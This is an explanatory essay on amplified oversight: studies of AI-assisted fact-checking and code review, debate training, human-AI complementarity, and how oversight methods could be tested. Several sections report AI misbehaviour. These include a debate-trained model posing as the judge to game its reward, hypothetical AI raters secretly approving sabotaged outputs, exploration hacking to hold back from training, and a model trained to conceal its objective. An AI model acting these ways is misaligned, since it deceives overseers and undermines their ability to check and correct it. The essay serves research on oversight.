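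Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI's advice on it. In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the combination's performance depended heavily on that skill.

This is discouraging for amplified oversight, which is meant for cases where the AI is stronger than people. On the full set of fact-checking sentences, people would be weaker than the AI, as the hotel-review judges were. But splitting the ratings by confidence gives people 280 sentences on which they are better than the AI. Jain and colleagues therefore tested assistance on those sentences, where they had more reason to expect it to help.

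Vaccaro and colleagues also found that showing people the AI's explanation or its confidence made no significant difference on average. But results varied widely between experiments, and they used AI systems older than today's language models.

### What CriticGPT added to human code review

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tested AI assistance for people reviewing code written by ChatGPT, work that developers already pay people to do. They trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to quote parts of an answer and explain what was wrong with them. For training data, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one. Contractors could then tell which critiques had found the bug, and the researchers trained CriticGPT on the contractors' preferences between critiques.

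The human reviewers came from the pool that helped train ChatGPT and had a median of five years' experience with Python. They spent around 50 minutes on each review and could run the code. In the assisted condition, reviewers started with CriticGPT's comments already filled in, and could keep, delete or rewrite them and add others. They often deleted comments but less often added their own.

Reviewers assisted by CriticGPT wrote much more comprehensive critiques than reviewers working alone, meaning they were less likely to leave out a serious problem. But their critiques were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. The reviewers contributed mainly by removing bad comments, so the assisted critiques contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, though still more than those of people working alone.

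Jain and colleagues cite CriticGPT as a case where assistance could not raise the team above the AI's own performance. This is true of comprehensiveness, but it understates what the human reviewers added. McAleese and colleagues could make CriticGPT write longer critiques, which caught more real bugs but also reported more that did not exist. Human-AI teams balanced the two better than CriticGPT alone did at any length tested. The researchers did not know which balance would be best for training, and they did not train a model on the assisted reviews to find out.

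They also ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a first contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were not about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, they showed the critique to a contractor. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second contractors rated only 6% of "flawless" answers that poorly. Much of this difference probably comes from real flaws that the first contractor missed. But there was no answer key, so some could come from contractors accepting criticism that sounded right.

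### What ten groups of fact-checkers saw

The fact-checking study did have golden labels, so Jain and colleagues could measure how often assistance misled people. Their assistant was the same AI system that had rated the sentences, and its output had five parts that they could show or hide:

- **Search results:** the AI's queries, with links and short extracts from the pages it found.
- **Evidence:** the passages the AI selected as most relevant, quoted word for word.
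- **Reasoning:** the separate claims in the sentence, with an explanation of whether the evidence supported each one.
- **Judgments:** the AI's rating of the sentence, and of each claim if the reasoning was also shown.
- **Confidence:** a level and a percentage, such as "low (65%)".

One group of raters worked without help, and eight groups saw different selections from this list. Any group that saw evidence also saw the search results. The tenth group saw two full reports without the confidence scores, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. Jain and colleagues call this the debate condition.

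Each group had about 72 people from the online panel, and nobody took part in more than one group. Each person gave about 36 ratings, on sentences from a set of 611 where the AI's confidence was 0.75 or lower. The main results cover the 280 sentences at or below the earlier threshold of 0.62. All the assisted groups were warned that the AI's information could be misleading.

The paper gives exact accuracies for these five groups:

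| What raters saw | Average accuracy on the 280 sentences | Compared with no help |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | |
| Search results | 68.7% | No significant difference |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | Better (p = 0.023) |
| Evidence, reasoning and judgments | 69.8% | No significant difference |
| Two opposing reports | 64.9% | No significant difference |

The other five groups saw other combinations of reasoning, judgments and confidence, and none did significantly better or worse than the unaided group. These are averages for individual raters, because there were too few ratings per sentence for majority votes to help. (One caption in the paper gives the unaided accuracy as 69.3%, but the appendix repeatedly gives 67.3%, and only the lower figure fits the results reported below.)

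Search results with quoted evidence were the only form of assistance that clearly helped, but this finding is not very secure. The researchers compared nine groups with the unaided one, and nine independent comparisons would have about a 37% chance of producing at least one significant result by luck.

In a smaller experiment, Jain and colleagues promised new groups of raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. With the bonus, raters who saw evidence were right 72.4% of the time and unaided raters 68.9%. This 3.5-point difference was a little over half the original six-point difference and was not statistically significant (p = 0.348). Evidence probably helps inexperienced raters, but the benefit could be smaller than the original experiment found.

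All the forms of assistance slowed raters down. Evidence added a lot of time, so raters may have done better because they worked longer on each sentence. But the group that saw only search results was the slowest and barely improved, which suggests that the choice of passages also mattered.

### When the AI was right and when it was wrong

The average accuracy of assisted raters depends on three numbers. If the AI is right on a share *a* of the sentences, and raters are right on a share *q*₁ of those and a share *q*₀ of the rest, their overall accuracy is

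*a* × *q*₁ + (1 − *a*) × *q*₀.

Assistance that persuades people to agree with the AI raises *q*₁ and lowers *q*₀. Jain and colleagues measured under-reliance as the gap between *q*₁ and 100%, and over-reliance as the drop in *q*₀ from its value for unaided raters. On the 280 sentences, *a* was 0.605.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right (*q*₁) | Accuracy when the AI was wrong (*q*₀) |
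|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and judgments | 86% | About 45% |

The 45% figure does not appear in the paper, but it follows from the group's overall accuracy of 69.8%. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and judgments were about 15 points more accurate where the AI was right and about 16 points less accurate where it was wrong. Their average accuracy hardly changed, even though the assistance strongly affected their ratings.

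Showing raters evidence significantly improved their accuracy when the AI was right (p = 0.009) and made no significant difference when it was wrong. Every other form of assistance that helped when the AI was right showed at least some sign of harm when it was wrong. Over-reliance was significant among raters who saw the AI's judgment and reasoning (p < 0.001), its judgment and confidence (p = 0.042), or all three (p < 0.001). Raters who saw only the judgment, or reasoning without a judgment, also did worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong. These differences were not significant, but at least one narrowly missed, so neither display is clearly safe.

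The case against showing reasoning and judgments together is stronger than the case for showing evidence, because the harm was larger than the benefit and its p-values were low enough that testing nine groups casts little doubt on it.

With a bonus for accuracy, unaided raters went from about 61% to 67% correct on the sentences the AI got wrong, so the bonus seems to have made people try harder. But even with the bonus, raters who saw the AI's reasoning and judgments did much worse on those sentences than unaided raters.

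Evidence may work better because it leaves the rater to draw the conclusion. In the example about strawberries and vitamin C, the quotations give the amount of the vitamin an adult needs and the amount in the fruit, and the rater has to compare the two. If the AI misunderstands a good source, a rater who sees only the quotation can still understand it correctly.

This also limits what the experiment can show about over-reliance. Jain and colleagues counted the AI as wrong whenever its final rating was wrong, even if the passages it had found were sound. They did not test how people respond when the passages are misleading. An AI system that had learned to persuade raters might choose true quotations that give a false impression, and hiding its conclusions would not protect people from that.

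The formula explains why the best form of assistance depends on which sentences people receive. When the AI is nearly always right, the gain from a higher *q*₁ outweighs the loss from a lower *q*₀. Some of the more persuasive displays outperformed evidence at higher confidence, but in that range the AI was more accurate than the assisted raters, so there was no reason to ask them.

### Why the two opposing reports did not help

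Raters who saw two opposing reports were about as accurate as unaided raters, both when the AI's own rating was right and when it was wrong. Overall, they were significantly less accurate than raters who saw evidence (p = 0.003).

One report of this kind caused over-reliance, but two did not. The second report seems to have cancelled the influence of the first, and it also cancelled the benefit. Jain and colleagues say raters may have ignored both reports, which together contained twice as much text as the next longest display. They also point out that they had not trained the AI to argue for both sides. They took the two reports from its ordinary runs, choosing the one on each side that a reward model scored highest.

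The two sides also did not reply to each other. A rater who noticed that the reports disagreed had to search two long documents for the reason, whereas a rebuttal could have pointed to the disputed passage. The result is a good reason not to give busy raters two long reports, but it is weak evidence about debates with short turns and replies.

### How much of the 91.3% came from practice

The ten groups had produced too few ratings for majority voting, so Jain and colleagues collected more from 264 people who saw search results and evidence, with an average of 6.4 ratings per sentence. Individual raters were right on 75.1% of the 280 sentences, and majority votes were right on 84.5%.

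Using those votes for the 280 sentences and the AI's ratings for the rest gave the right answer on 91.3% of all 1,918 sentences, the highest accuracy in the study. The AI alone reached 87.7%, and combining its ratings with the unaided votes from the first round gave 89.3%. The improvement from 89.3% to 91.3% was significant (p = 0.001).

But the raters behind the two figures differed in more than the help they received. To get enough ratings, the researchers opened the follow-up to everyone who had taken part in the earlier experiments, so many of its raters may already have had practice. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that this could be one reason for the high accuracy.

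The later round of ratings came from the same pool of raters after they had gained more experience, so it can be used to estimate how much practice mattered. The researchers ran four experiments, one without help and three with different displays, averaging 471 people each.

| Round and assistance | Individual accuracy on the 280 sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 when combined with the AI |
|---|---|---|
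| First round, no help | Not reported | 89.3% |
| Ten-group experiment, no help | 67.3% | Not reported |
| Follow-up, evidence | 75.1% | 91.3% |
| Later round, no help | 74.1% | 90.3% |
| Later round, evidence | No significant difference from no help | 90.5% |
| Later round, evidence, reasoning and judgments | No significant difference from no help | 89.3% |
| Later round, the same with confidence | 70.0% | 88.9% |

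Experienced raters without help were individually 74.1% accurate, almost the same as the follow-up raters with evidence, who were 75.1% accurate. Combining the unassisted raters' votes with the AI gave 90.3% accuracy, so about half of the improvement from 89.3% to 91.3% could have come from practice alone.

The remaining percentage point amounts to about 19 sentences. Some of those may be explained by the later round having only 3.6 ratings per sentence, which made its majority votes less reliable. If raters were right 74% of the time and made mistakes independently, a majority vote among three would be right about 83% of the time, and among five about 89%. On 280 sentences, that is a difference of about 15 sentences. Real raters make some of the same mistakes, so the true effect is probably smaller.

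The fairest test of whether evidence helps experienced raters compares the groups in the later round, who worked at the same time and gave the same number of ratings. Evidence raised the combined accuracy from 90.3% to 90.5%, a difference of about four sentences, and its effect on individual ratings was not significant. Experienced raters with evidence achieved the 91.3% figure, but the evidence may have contributed little to it. The case for combining human and AI ratings is stronger, because the combination beat the AI alone in every round, with or without assistance.

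Raters may also have improved for reasons other than practice. The people who kept returning may have been better at the task from the start. Some had also used the AI's evidence in earlier rounds and may have learned from it how to search. If so, the assistance had a lasting benefit that this comparison would not measure. Jain and colleagues suggest building assistants that deliberately teach raters.

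Experienced raters who saw the AI's reasoning, judgments and confidence were right on 70.0% of the 280 sentences, compared with 74.1% for unaided raters (p = 0.004). They were still more accurate than the AI, so combining their votes with its ratings was better than using the AI alone. However, the developers would have got better ratings by not showing raters the AI's output.

### Whether feedback would help raters use the AI

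Jain and colleagues gave raters immediate feedback on a tutorial quiz, but do not mention telling them whether their ratings of the test sentences were right. Without that feedback, raters can get better at fact-checking but have little chance to learn when the AI is likely to be wrong.

Feedback may matter a great deal. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the 74 papers reviewed by Vaccaro and colleagues. Only ten included a condition in which participants learned the correct answers. The typical experiment had one session of about 30 cases and no practice.

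When people saw AI explanations but got no feedback, the human-AI combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.31). When people got both explanations and feedback, the combination did better (*g* = 0.30). The second estimate comes from only 24 results, and its 95% credible interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero or negative. None of the experiments compared the same task with and without feedback, which Berger and colleagues say is necessary to establish whether feedback caused the difference.

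Developers could try to teach raters about the AI's mistakes by mixing in sentences that have golden labels and telling raters the answers. A rater who had repeatedly seen the AI misread dates, for example, might learn to check them. This would be harder on the tasks Google DeepMind ultimately wants amplified oversight for, because even experts may not know the correct answers. Raters would have to learn from easier cases, where the AI might make different mistakes.

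### Assistance on other tasks

Two 2026 studies led by Jain tested other forms of assistance on a wider range of tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, raters saw the two answers GPT-5-mini rated most likely, with a short explanation of each. On the 122 test questions where the AI's confidence was lowest, this raised the accuracy of human majority votes from 28.4% to 38.3%. The AI alone scored 37.7%, about one question fewer.

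People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, but only the first increase was statistically significant. The paper calls this pattern over-reliance. It would not count as over-reliance under the fact-checking study's definition, because people did no worse with the AI than alone. Still, they improved mainly by adopting the AI's correct answers, which does little to catch its errors. They also tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right.

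The same study tried splitting each question into smaller parts, about nine on average. The AI answered the parts it was confident about and left the rest, about a fifth, to people. It then combined all the answers. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long stories and fell by almost 42 points on graduate-level science questions. These figures are very rough because each task had only about 15 questions on average.

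The method did not help on deception tasks, and the researchers think the likely reason was the assistant's choice of smaller questions. For example, when a rater had to decide whether an AI system was behaving suspiciously in a conversation about gardening, the assistant produced questions about the gardening advice but none about deception. People can answer every smaller question correctly and still miss the problem if the AI has left out the important one.

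*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* changed both methods to address such problems. In one method, raters now saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet, in random order and without the model's confidence in them. In the other, Gemini had to explain how each smaller question related to the overall task. The accuracies below are for the most common answer among three raters.

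| Assistance | Overall human accuracy | Change when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three candidate answers from Sonnet | 62.5% without help, 61.7% with it | +7.3 points | 36.7% without help, 20.6% with it |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 62.5% without help, 64.5% with it | +11.5 points | 36.2% without help, 21.8% with it |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes. Without help, they were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all cases. With the three candidates, that share fell to about 7%. Even a perfect method of choosing between the human and AI answers would have been about 72% accurate with the assisted answers, compared with 78% with the unassisted ones.

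Some of the lost corrections directly concerned safety. Unaided people correctly judged 89.7% of a set of detailed but unsafe plans for AI agents, compared with 81.2% for those who saw candidate answers and 84.9% for those who received smaller questions.

Offering alternatives did not make people consider them carefully. On one deception dataset, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. Raters given the smaller questions often had little left to do. On questions about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the answers, so raters mostly reviewed its work.

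These figures probably mix the effect of assistance with other differences. The paper describes its comparisons as observational, so they don't establish that assistance caused the changes. The researchers also counted the AI as right or wrong based on the answers it gave when working alone, which could differ from the advice raters saw. On two factual datasets, the AI had a search tool when working alone but not when assisting people. This may help explain why human accuracy fell by 26 points on one of those datasets when raters saw the three candidates.

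Selecting answers by confidence afterwards did not fully undo the loss of accuracy. In a comparison on 1,936 test cases, the researchers used whichever answer had the higher rescaled confidence. Where Sonnet was wrong, the combined answers were still 7.2 points less accurate with assisted raters than with unaided ones. People who had worked through Gemini's smaller questions also reported higher confidence, so their answers were used more often.

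Neither of these studies tested giving people search results and quoted evidence without the AI's conclusions. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* recommends starting further work with that approach. It also suggests asking people for their own judgment before showing them any advice, and testing both ideas on cases where the AI is confident and wrong.

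## Whether people are still needed once AI raters are more accurate

People added 1.6 percentage points to the AI's accuracy in the fact-checking study and almost nothing in the next two studies. If AI raters keep improving, developers may reasonably ask why they should pay people to rate. Jain and colleagues give three reasons to keep people involved: people may retain abilities that AI lacks, they have authority on what people value, and developers can't fully trust AI raters that might sabotage the rating.

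People can do three different jobs in oversight. They can rate single outputs, as they did in the fact-checking study. They can train the AI raters and check their work. Or they can write the standards that AI raters apply, such as the rules in Constitutional AI. Jain and colleagues accept that developers might hand the first job entirely to AI and still need people for the other two.

### The case for leaving the rating to AI

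Human ratings take a lot of time. In the first round of the fact-checking study, raters produced about 25 ratings an hour, and each sentence received 5.5 ratings on average. That is about 13 minutes of work per sentence, or more than 200,000 hours for a million sentences. Sending people only the 15% of sentences on which the AI was unsure would reduce this to about 32,000 hours. But at the same pace, rating the 280 low-confidence sentences would take about 61 hours and add only about 31 correct ratings, or two hours of work for each one.

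Human ratings can also make the result worse. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, the AI was right 19 percentage points more often than a majority vote of people. Since people were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, the AI must have been right and people wrong on about 28%. A developer who always sided with the people when they disagreed with the AI would introduce about three mistakes for every one corrected. People did better than the AI on only one of the eight sets of questions, by one question out of 60.

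The AI in that study was GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one would probably leave people even less to add. But the human raters were members of the public. The paper notes that experts might do much better, particularly on the science questions, though they also cost more.

Jain and colleagues accept this argument. If AI alone consistently outperforms human-AI teams, which they call the default trajectory, they see "little rationale for retaining humans in most decision-making loops". They also want complementarity for reasons beyond accuracy: the human oversight that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires, the danger of people losing power to AI systems, and the loss of jobs. These are good reasons to want people to contribute, but they don't show that people can. A person who is legally required to review an AI's decisions but can't tell when it is wrong will probably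 approve whatever it recommends.

### Abilities that people may keep

AI can be better than people at a subject overall and still fail on particular problems. Splitting ratings by confidence is one way to find these problems and give them to people. This stops working if AI improves until few such problems are left, or if developers can't find the ones that remain, a difficulty that already arose in the follow-up studies. Any method of finding them would also need retesting with each new model, because the problems on which people do better will change.

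Another version of the argument applies even if AI raters are more accurate on average, because a model in training can learn to produce whatever its rater gets wrong. Suppose an AI rater is wrong on 5% of a fixed test and people are wrong on 25%. If the model learns to always give one kind of answer that the AI rater misjudges, the AI rater will be wrong about almost everything it sees, while people might still be right three-quarters of the time. Jain and colleagues suggest that a human-AI team could be harder to exploit than either alone, and that people may be harder to fool in general.

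In Google DeepMind's debate training, the model wrote comments in which it posed as the judge. A person would probably have noticed them, but the experiment used an AI critic as the remedy. If developers can combine several AI models whose weaknesses differ enough, they don't need people for this purpose. People also have weaknesses that a model can learn to exploit, such as a preference for long and agreeable answers.

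None of the complementarity studies trained a model on the combined ratings, so they don't show whether a human-AI team would be harder to exploit than several AI raters. This is the only reason of the three that directly supports having people rate single outputs, and it holds only while people catch mistakes that other AI systems miss.

### Who decides what people value

Jain and colleagues argue that on questions of human preference, people are more accurate than AI by definition. They add that values change, and that AI is unlikely to work out what people want in completely new situations without asking them.

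A commenter on the December 2024 post by Bridgers and colleagues disputed this, arguing that an answer isn't right just because a person gave it. People answer the same question differently in different contexts, and when asked about their own answer, they may disagree with it or even prefer an AI's way of deciding. The commenter also expected AI to become good enough to predict what people would say in new situations.

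Bridgers replied that people can be wrong about their own values, for example when they are rushed or have poor incentives. But she claimed that if nobody would endorse an action even under the best conditions, it is not in line with human values. People are therefore the source of information about human values, however hard it is to get it from them. The commenter agreed with this much.

They still disagreed about how much people need to do. Bridgers gave the example of writing a constitution for an AI system to follow. Carefully selected and trained people would answer and discuss a series of questions. The AI would turn their answers into a draft and show how it would apply the draft in different situations. The people would then criticise the draft, which could reveal values the AI had missed or exceptions they had forgotten to mention. The AI could object if a criticism contradicted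 something they had said earlier. Bridgers contrasted this with an AI system that writes its own constitution without consulting anyone.

The commenter thought a plan based on making people more accurate was doomed because people are inconsistent even in neutral conditions, and their conclusions depend on what they happen to have read and how someone presents the arguments. The snap judgements that careful deliberation would remove may also be an important part of being human. The commenter wanted AI to learn an account of human values that allows for this inconsistency. A committee reviewing an AI's proposal is a physical system, so a capable enough AI could predict its verdict and use the prediction as feedback. If the prediction is accurate, the committee doesn't need to meet. The commenter added that a real committee is easier to manipulate than a predicted one.

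Bridgers asked how anyone would know that the prediction was accurate. This is a good reply, but checking may take little human work. If developers convene a real committee for 300 randomly chosen decisions and the AI has predicted every verdict correctly, they can be about 95% confident that it is wrong on at most 1% of decisions of that kind, even if there are a million of them. Bridgers accepted that human input could become more limited if the AI passed such an evaluation, but she expected some human input to remain necessary because values change and the system might drift. A sample of past decisions is also weak evidence about a situation unlike any of them, and a deceptive system might predict honestly only while developers were checking.

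The committee proposal also does not specify which committee the AI should predict. A committee's verdict depends on who its members are, what they read and how long they deliberate, and someone has to make those choices. This is a strong reason to give people a say in the standards, but a much weaker reason to have them rate each output. AI could still do most of the drafting of the standards. Whether a sentence about lakes is true does not depend on anyone's preferences, and once people have settled a standard, an AI rater may be better at recognising which outputs meet it.

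### Raters that might sabotage the rating

An AI rater can be very accurate and still be untrustworthy. Suppose one kind of sabotage occurs in one output out of 10,000. A rater that deliberately approved those outputs and rated everything else correctly would be right 99.99% of the time. High accuracy is therefore little evidence that an AI rater is honest. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that people can also scheme, but point out that society has much more experience deciding which people to trust and guarding against those who abuse that trust.

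This is mainly an argument for people to check the AI raters. Having people rate a random sample of outputs would not achieve much, because in the example a sample of 1,000 would have only about a 10% chance of including any of the sabotaged outputs, and the person who received one might not recognise the problem. Planting known failures, as developers can do with any AI judge, would work better.

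Checking AI raters gets harder as they improve. A person who can't follow an output can't tell whether the rater is lying about it, and may have to ask another AI system, which might not be trustworthy either. Jain and colleagues also expect that expert answers to compare the ratings with will become harder to collect. Successful safety research could reduce the need for checking. If developers learned to verify a rater's honesty from its internal activations, for example, they would have less reason to prefer people. Until then, distrust is a good reason for people to control how developers test AI raters, even if AI does most of the testing.

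### Sampura Research

Jain, one of two lead authors on the fact-checking study, left Google DeepMind in May 2026. He and Joshua Jacob, another former Google employee, started Sampura Research, a London nonprofit that works on combining human and AI judgement. Its job advertisement for a *Founding Member of Technical Staff* describes the founders as members of DeepMind's alignment and human data teams.

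The founders wrote in their announcement that AI development makes too little use of people's strengths, and that they had left to pursue complementarity on a scale they couldn't reach inside a larger lab. Deccan Chronicle's *Former Google Researchers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, presents the project as a challenge to companies that use AI to oversee AI. Bloomberg's account, which is largely Jain's side of the story, is that some of his colleagues were discouraged by the modest advantage over AI alone in the team's research. He thought there was much more to find, they disagreed, and he left the team. He then continued the work in his own time, paying for some of the computing himself.

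The money comes from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. The founders put the grant at $11 million, with $7 million for the first year and another $4 million pledged. Bloomberg reported $6.5 million raised and $4.2 million pledged, which round to the founders' figures, but wrote that the funding covers 18 months. Sampura Research has a team of fewer than ten and has budgeted about $1 million a quarter for computing and human data.

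Sampura uses "judge" for any person, AI system or combination of the two that assesses whether an AI's behaviour is correct and aligned. The founders plan to spend the first six months building better judges to rate outputs, the task where the evidence that people can help is weakest. They will also publish a leaderboard comparing hybrid judges with AI-only judges and human reviewers. They then want to prepare the judges for use in training, evaluation and monitoring at the leading AI companies, possibly testing them first with outside evaluators. Later they intend to work on the specifications that judges apply, because even a perfect judge gives bad results if the specification is wrong.

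The choice of test questions will affect how useful people appear. *Human AI Complementarity for Identifying Harm*, a Manifund funding request for a spring 2026 project that followed Jain's autumn 2025 work, proposed tasks where people and AI each score below 70%. Such tasks leave room for better methods to raise scores, but a gain on them would probably overstate what people can add to ordinary rating.

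Comments under the announcement raised several objections. Writing answers for a leaderboard that exposes the best models' weaknesses will probably require a lot of human labour. Reasonable people disagree about some of the proposed subjects, such as cultural bias and dependence on AI companions. The leaderboard could also recreate the specification problem that the founders want to solve, because researchers would improve their judges against a fixed measure that might be wrong. The founders hope to help safety more than capabilities, but they also want their methods to work on data about capabilities, so better judges could speed up both.

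Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, told Bloomberg that the industry relies too heavily on general benchmarks and that researchers should test AI for the specific ways people use it. A hybrid judge that does well on average could still judge medical advice poorly, so the leaderboard will be more informative if it reports results by type of use.

Jain and Jacob say they are open to the possibility that AI will turn out to be the best judge of AI. Including AI-only judges on the leaderboard gives them a way to find out.

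### What Google DeepMind has said about continuing

Google DeepMind does not appear to have said publicly whether it will continue its research on combining human and AI ratings. In a December 2025 interview with Wiblin, before Jain left, Shah said his team increasingly needed people to put obvious safety measures into practice. For misalignment and internal use, he expected the company's medium-term argument for Gemini's safety to rely mostly on its second line of defence, monitoring and restriction.

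Neither remark rules out further work with human raters. In the interview transcript, *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety*, Shah says that his team often plans for problems between three months and five years away. People may well still have something to add in that period. But the amplified oversight group was concentrating on debate in July 2026, which suggests that combining human and AI ratings is now a lower priority.

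## What would count as amplified oversight working

Google DeepMind can't check directly whether debate, or any other form of amplified oversight, reaches its aim. The aim is feedback as good as a person could give who understood all of the AI system's reasons and had unlimited time to reflect. No such person exists for researchers to compare a judge with, so they rely on easier tests:

| Test | What it measures | What it misses |
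|---|---|---|
| Judges do better with the method than by answering directly | Whether the method tells judges anything useful | Whether the benefit lasts once models train against the judge |
| Judges become more accurate as debaters become stronger | Whether the method might keep working as models improve | Debaters stronger than any that exist |
| People and AI together do better than either alone | Whether people add something the AI lacks | Mistakes that people and the AI share |
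| People follow the AI when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong | Whether people would catch a faulty AI | Cases where nobody knows if the AI is right |
| A proof shows that honesty wins at a feasible cost | Whether a clever liar could exploit the rules | Whether real judges and real training fit the proof's assumptions |

A method can pass one of these tests and fail another. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, people and AI together did better than either alone, judging 91.3% of the sentences correctly, compared with 87.7% for the AI by itself. But when people saw the same AI's reasoning and judgements, they accepted many of its mistakes.

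A human-AI team also finds it harder to be more accurate than the AI alone as the AI improves. Suppose people who review an AI's ratings keep 95% of the right ones and correct half of the wrong ones. If the AI is right 90% of the time, their review raises accuracy to 90.5%. If a better AI is right 95% of the time, the same people, reviewing in the same way, lower accuracy to about 92.8%. Jain and colleagues call complementarity a "moving target" for a related reason. Assistance that had helped their raters stopped helping as the raters gained practice.

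### The bar in the 2024 study

In their 2024 study of weak judges, Kenton and colleagues wrote that it would have been strong evidence for debate if judges had done significantly better after a debate than judges with neither the debate nor the hidden article, or had even matched judges who had read the article. They reported that "we see neither".

If a judge who hears two debaters argue about a story does better than a judge who has no access to it, that shows only that the debaters passed on something useful. It is much harder for the judge to do as well as someone who has read the story. If that happens, leaving the reading to the debaters has not made the judgment worse, and developers could then hope for the same result with a document too long for anyone to read.

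"Neither" is a little too strong for the tasks with a hidden text, though it fits the other tasks better. On the hidden-text tasks, three of the four judges did better after a debate than with no article and no debate, but none did as well as after reading the article.

Kenton and colleagues had hoped better debaters would help judges more, but they regard the small effect they found as a weakly positive sign.

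The choice of task can determine the result of such a test. Shah and colleagues point out that on a simple task, ordinary human feedback already works quite well, so debate has little to add. On a task too complex for current models, training never gets started. Debate should show its advantage on tasks between these extremes, where debaters have many possible answers to explore. A disappointing result may therefore mean only that researchers chose the wrong task. This is a reasonable explanation, but it makes the case for debate hard to refute unless researchers say beforehand which tasks they expect debate to help with.

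### What a training experiment would have to measure

The 2024 study tested judges on a fixed set of questions, but in training, the judge's verdicts change what the model writes next.

A judge that accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones would score 95% on a test with equal numbers of each. Suppose a model in training makes 100,000 attempts at problems so hard that only 100 are right. The judge would accept 95 of those and 4,995 of the wrong ones. About 98% of the rewarded attempts would be wrong, and training would make the model more likely to produce attempts like them.

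Kenton and colleagues did not train their debaters. They hoped that a later experiment with training would show both the judge's accuracy and the debaters' skill at the task improving over time.

Neither measure is enough alone. A judge that rejects everything is 100% accurate if the model gets every answer wrong. The debaters' skill might also improve for reasons unrelated to debate, so researchers need a comparison run with the same judge and no opponent. They also need to keep an answer key out of the training and use it to check the model's own answers. They should continue training after the results look good, because a model may take a long time to learn to fool its judge.

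Google DeepMind's 2026 experiment on training debaters met most of these requirements, but it did not use human judges or questions without definite answers. Only the answer key showed that the model trained without a critic was getting worse.

Even a good training curve can mislead if the model is holding back. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) discusses exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. For example, a debater might never use a strong counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Its results would then level off as if it had learned everything it could.

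One check Buhl and colleagues suggest is to freeze one debater and train its opponent further. If the frozen debater's reward barely falls, the opponent has found no weakness to exploit, which is some evidence that the frozen debater was already playing as well as it could. But the opponent is a similar model and could be holding back too. They write that nobody yet knows how to get robust guarantees against exploration hacking, and they strongly expect that researchers will need new techniques for looking inside the model.

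### Who says which rating was right

Most of these tests score judges or raters against golden labels. In the fact-checking study, people trained in the task supplied those labels. This works as long as the people supplying the labels are better at the task than the raters being assessed. Once an AI system surpasses the best experts, a disagreement between them could be either side's mistake.

Suppose experts label a set of yes-or-no questions and get 95% of them right. A new AI rater that is right 99% of the time, and makes its mistakes independently of theirs, will agree with only about 94% of the labels. A rater that has learned to copy the experts, including their mistakes, will agree with every label but be right only 95% of the time. If developers choose between the two by how often they agree with the labels, they will choose the less accurate one.

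Researchers can avoid this by asking questions whose answers experts know and hiding from the judge the material the experts used to answer them. The debates about hidden stories work this way. The answer key is reliable, but the test covers only questions that experts can answer. Researchers also have to create the capability gap artificially. Shah and colleagues note that hiding a text leaves the judge's reasoning intact, while a weaker language model used as the judge may reason so badly that its verdicts are mostly noise.

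Another option is to plant errors, as OpenAI did when it paid contractors to insert bugs into code before testing CriticGPT. A person who changes one clause in a contract of several thousand pages knows that the clause is wrong, so researchers can test oversight even of work that no expert can fully assess. They can measure how many planted errors the judge finds, but not how many others it misses. If the judge reports an error that nobody planted, they may be unable to tell whether it is a false alarm or a real error.

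Shah and colleagues use a similar idea in what they call alignment stress tests, in which one group tries to show that an assumption behind a safety plan is false. They describe a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, who trained a language model to have an objective and not to reveal it. Other teams then had to find out what was wrong with the model. Several succeeded, but the team that could not see the training data failed.

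Such tests are better at finding weaknesses than at ruling them out, because the attackers may not have thought of the best attack. In 2018, researchers presented defences meant to protect image classifiers from deliberately misleading pictures. Seven of them relied on obfuscated gradients, which hide from an attacker how small changes to a picture affect the result. A few months later, Athalye and colleagues had fully defeated six of the seven and partly defeated the other. Shah and colleagues suggest giving the attackers unrealistic advantages to make up for attacks that nobody has invented yet.

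Researchers can also choose tasks whose answers become known later, such as forecasting an event or predicting a new material's strength before an experiment measures it. They can then recognise when an AI system was right and every expert was wrong. But the outcome may take years to arrive, and it does not always show which judgement was good. AlphaGo's victory in the game with Move 37 is evidence that it played well overall, but much weaker evidence that the move itself was good. Developers also need amplified oversight least for tasks with clear outcomes, since they could often train on the outcomes directly. Buhl and colleagues warn that good human judgement in a checkable field such as mathematics may not carry over to fields where nobody can check answers.

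They propose a method that doesn't need labels for individual answers. They imagine a process, M, that writes out every possible argument and counterargument about a question and has a judge consider every path through them. M would take far too many resources to run. But if we can prove that debate gives nearly the same answers as M, and we have good reasons to think M's answers are true, then debate's answers should be true too.

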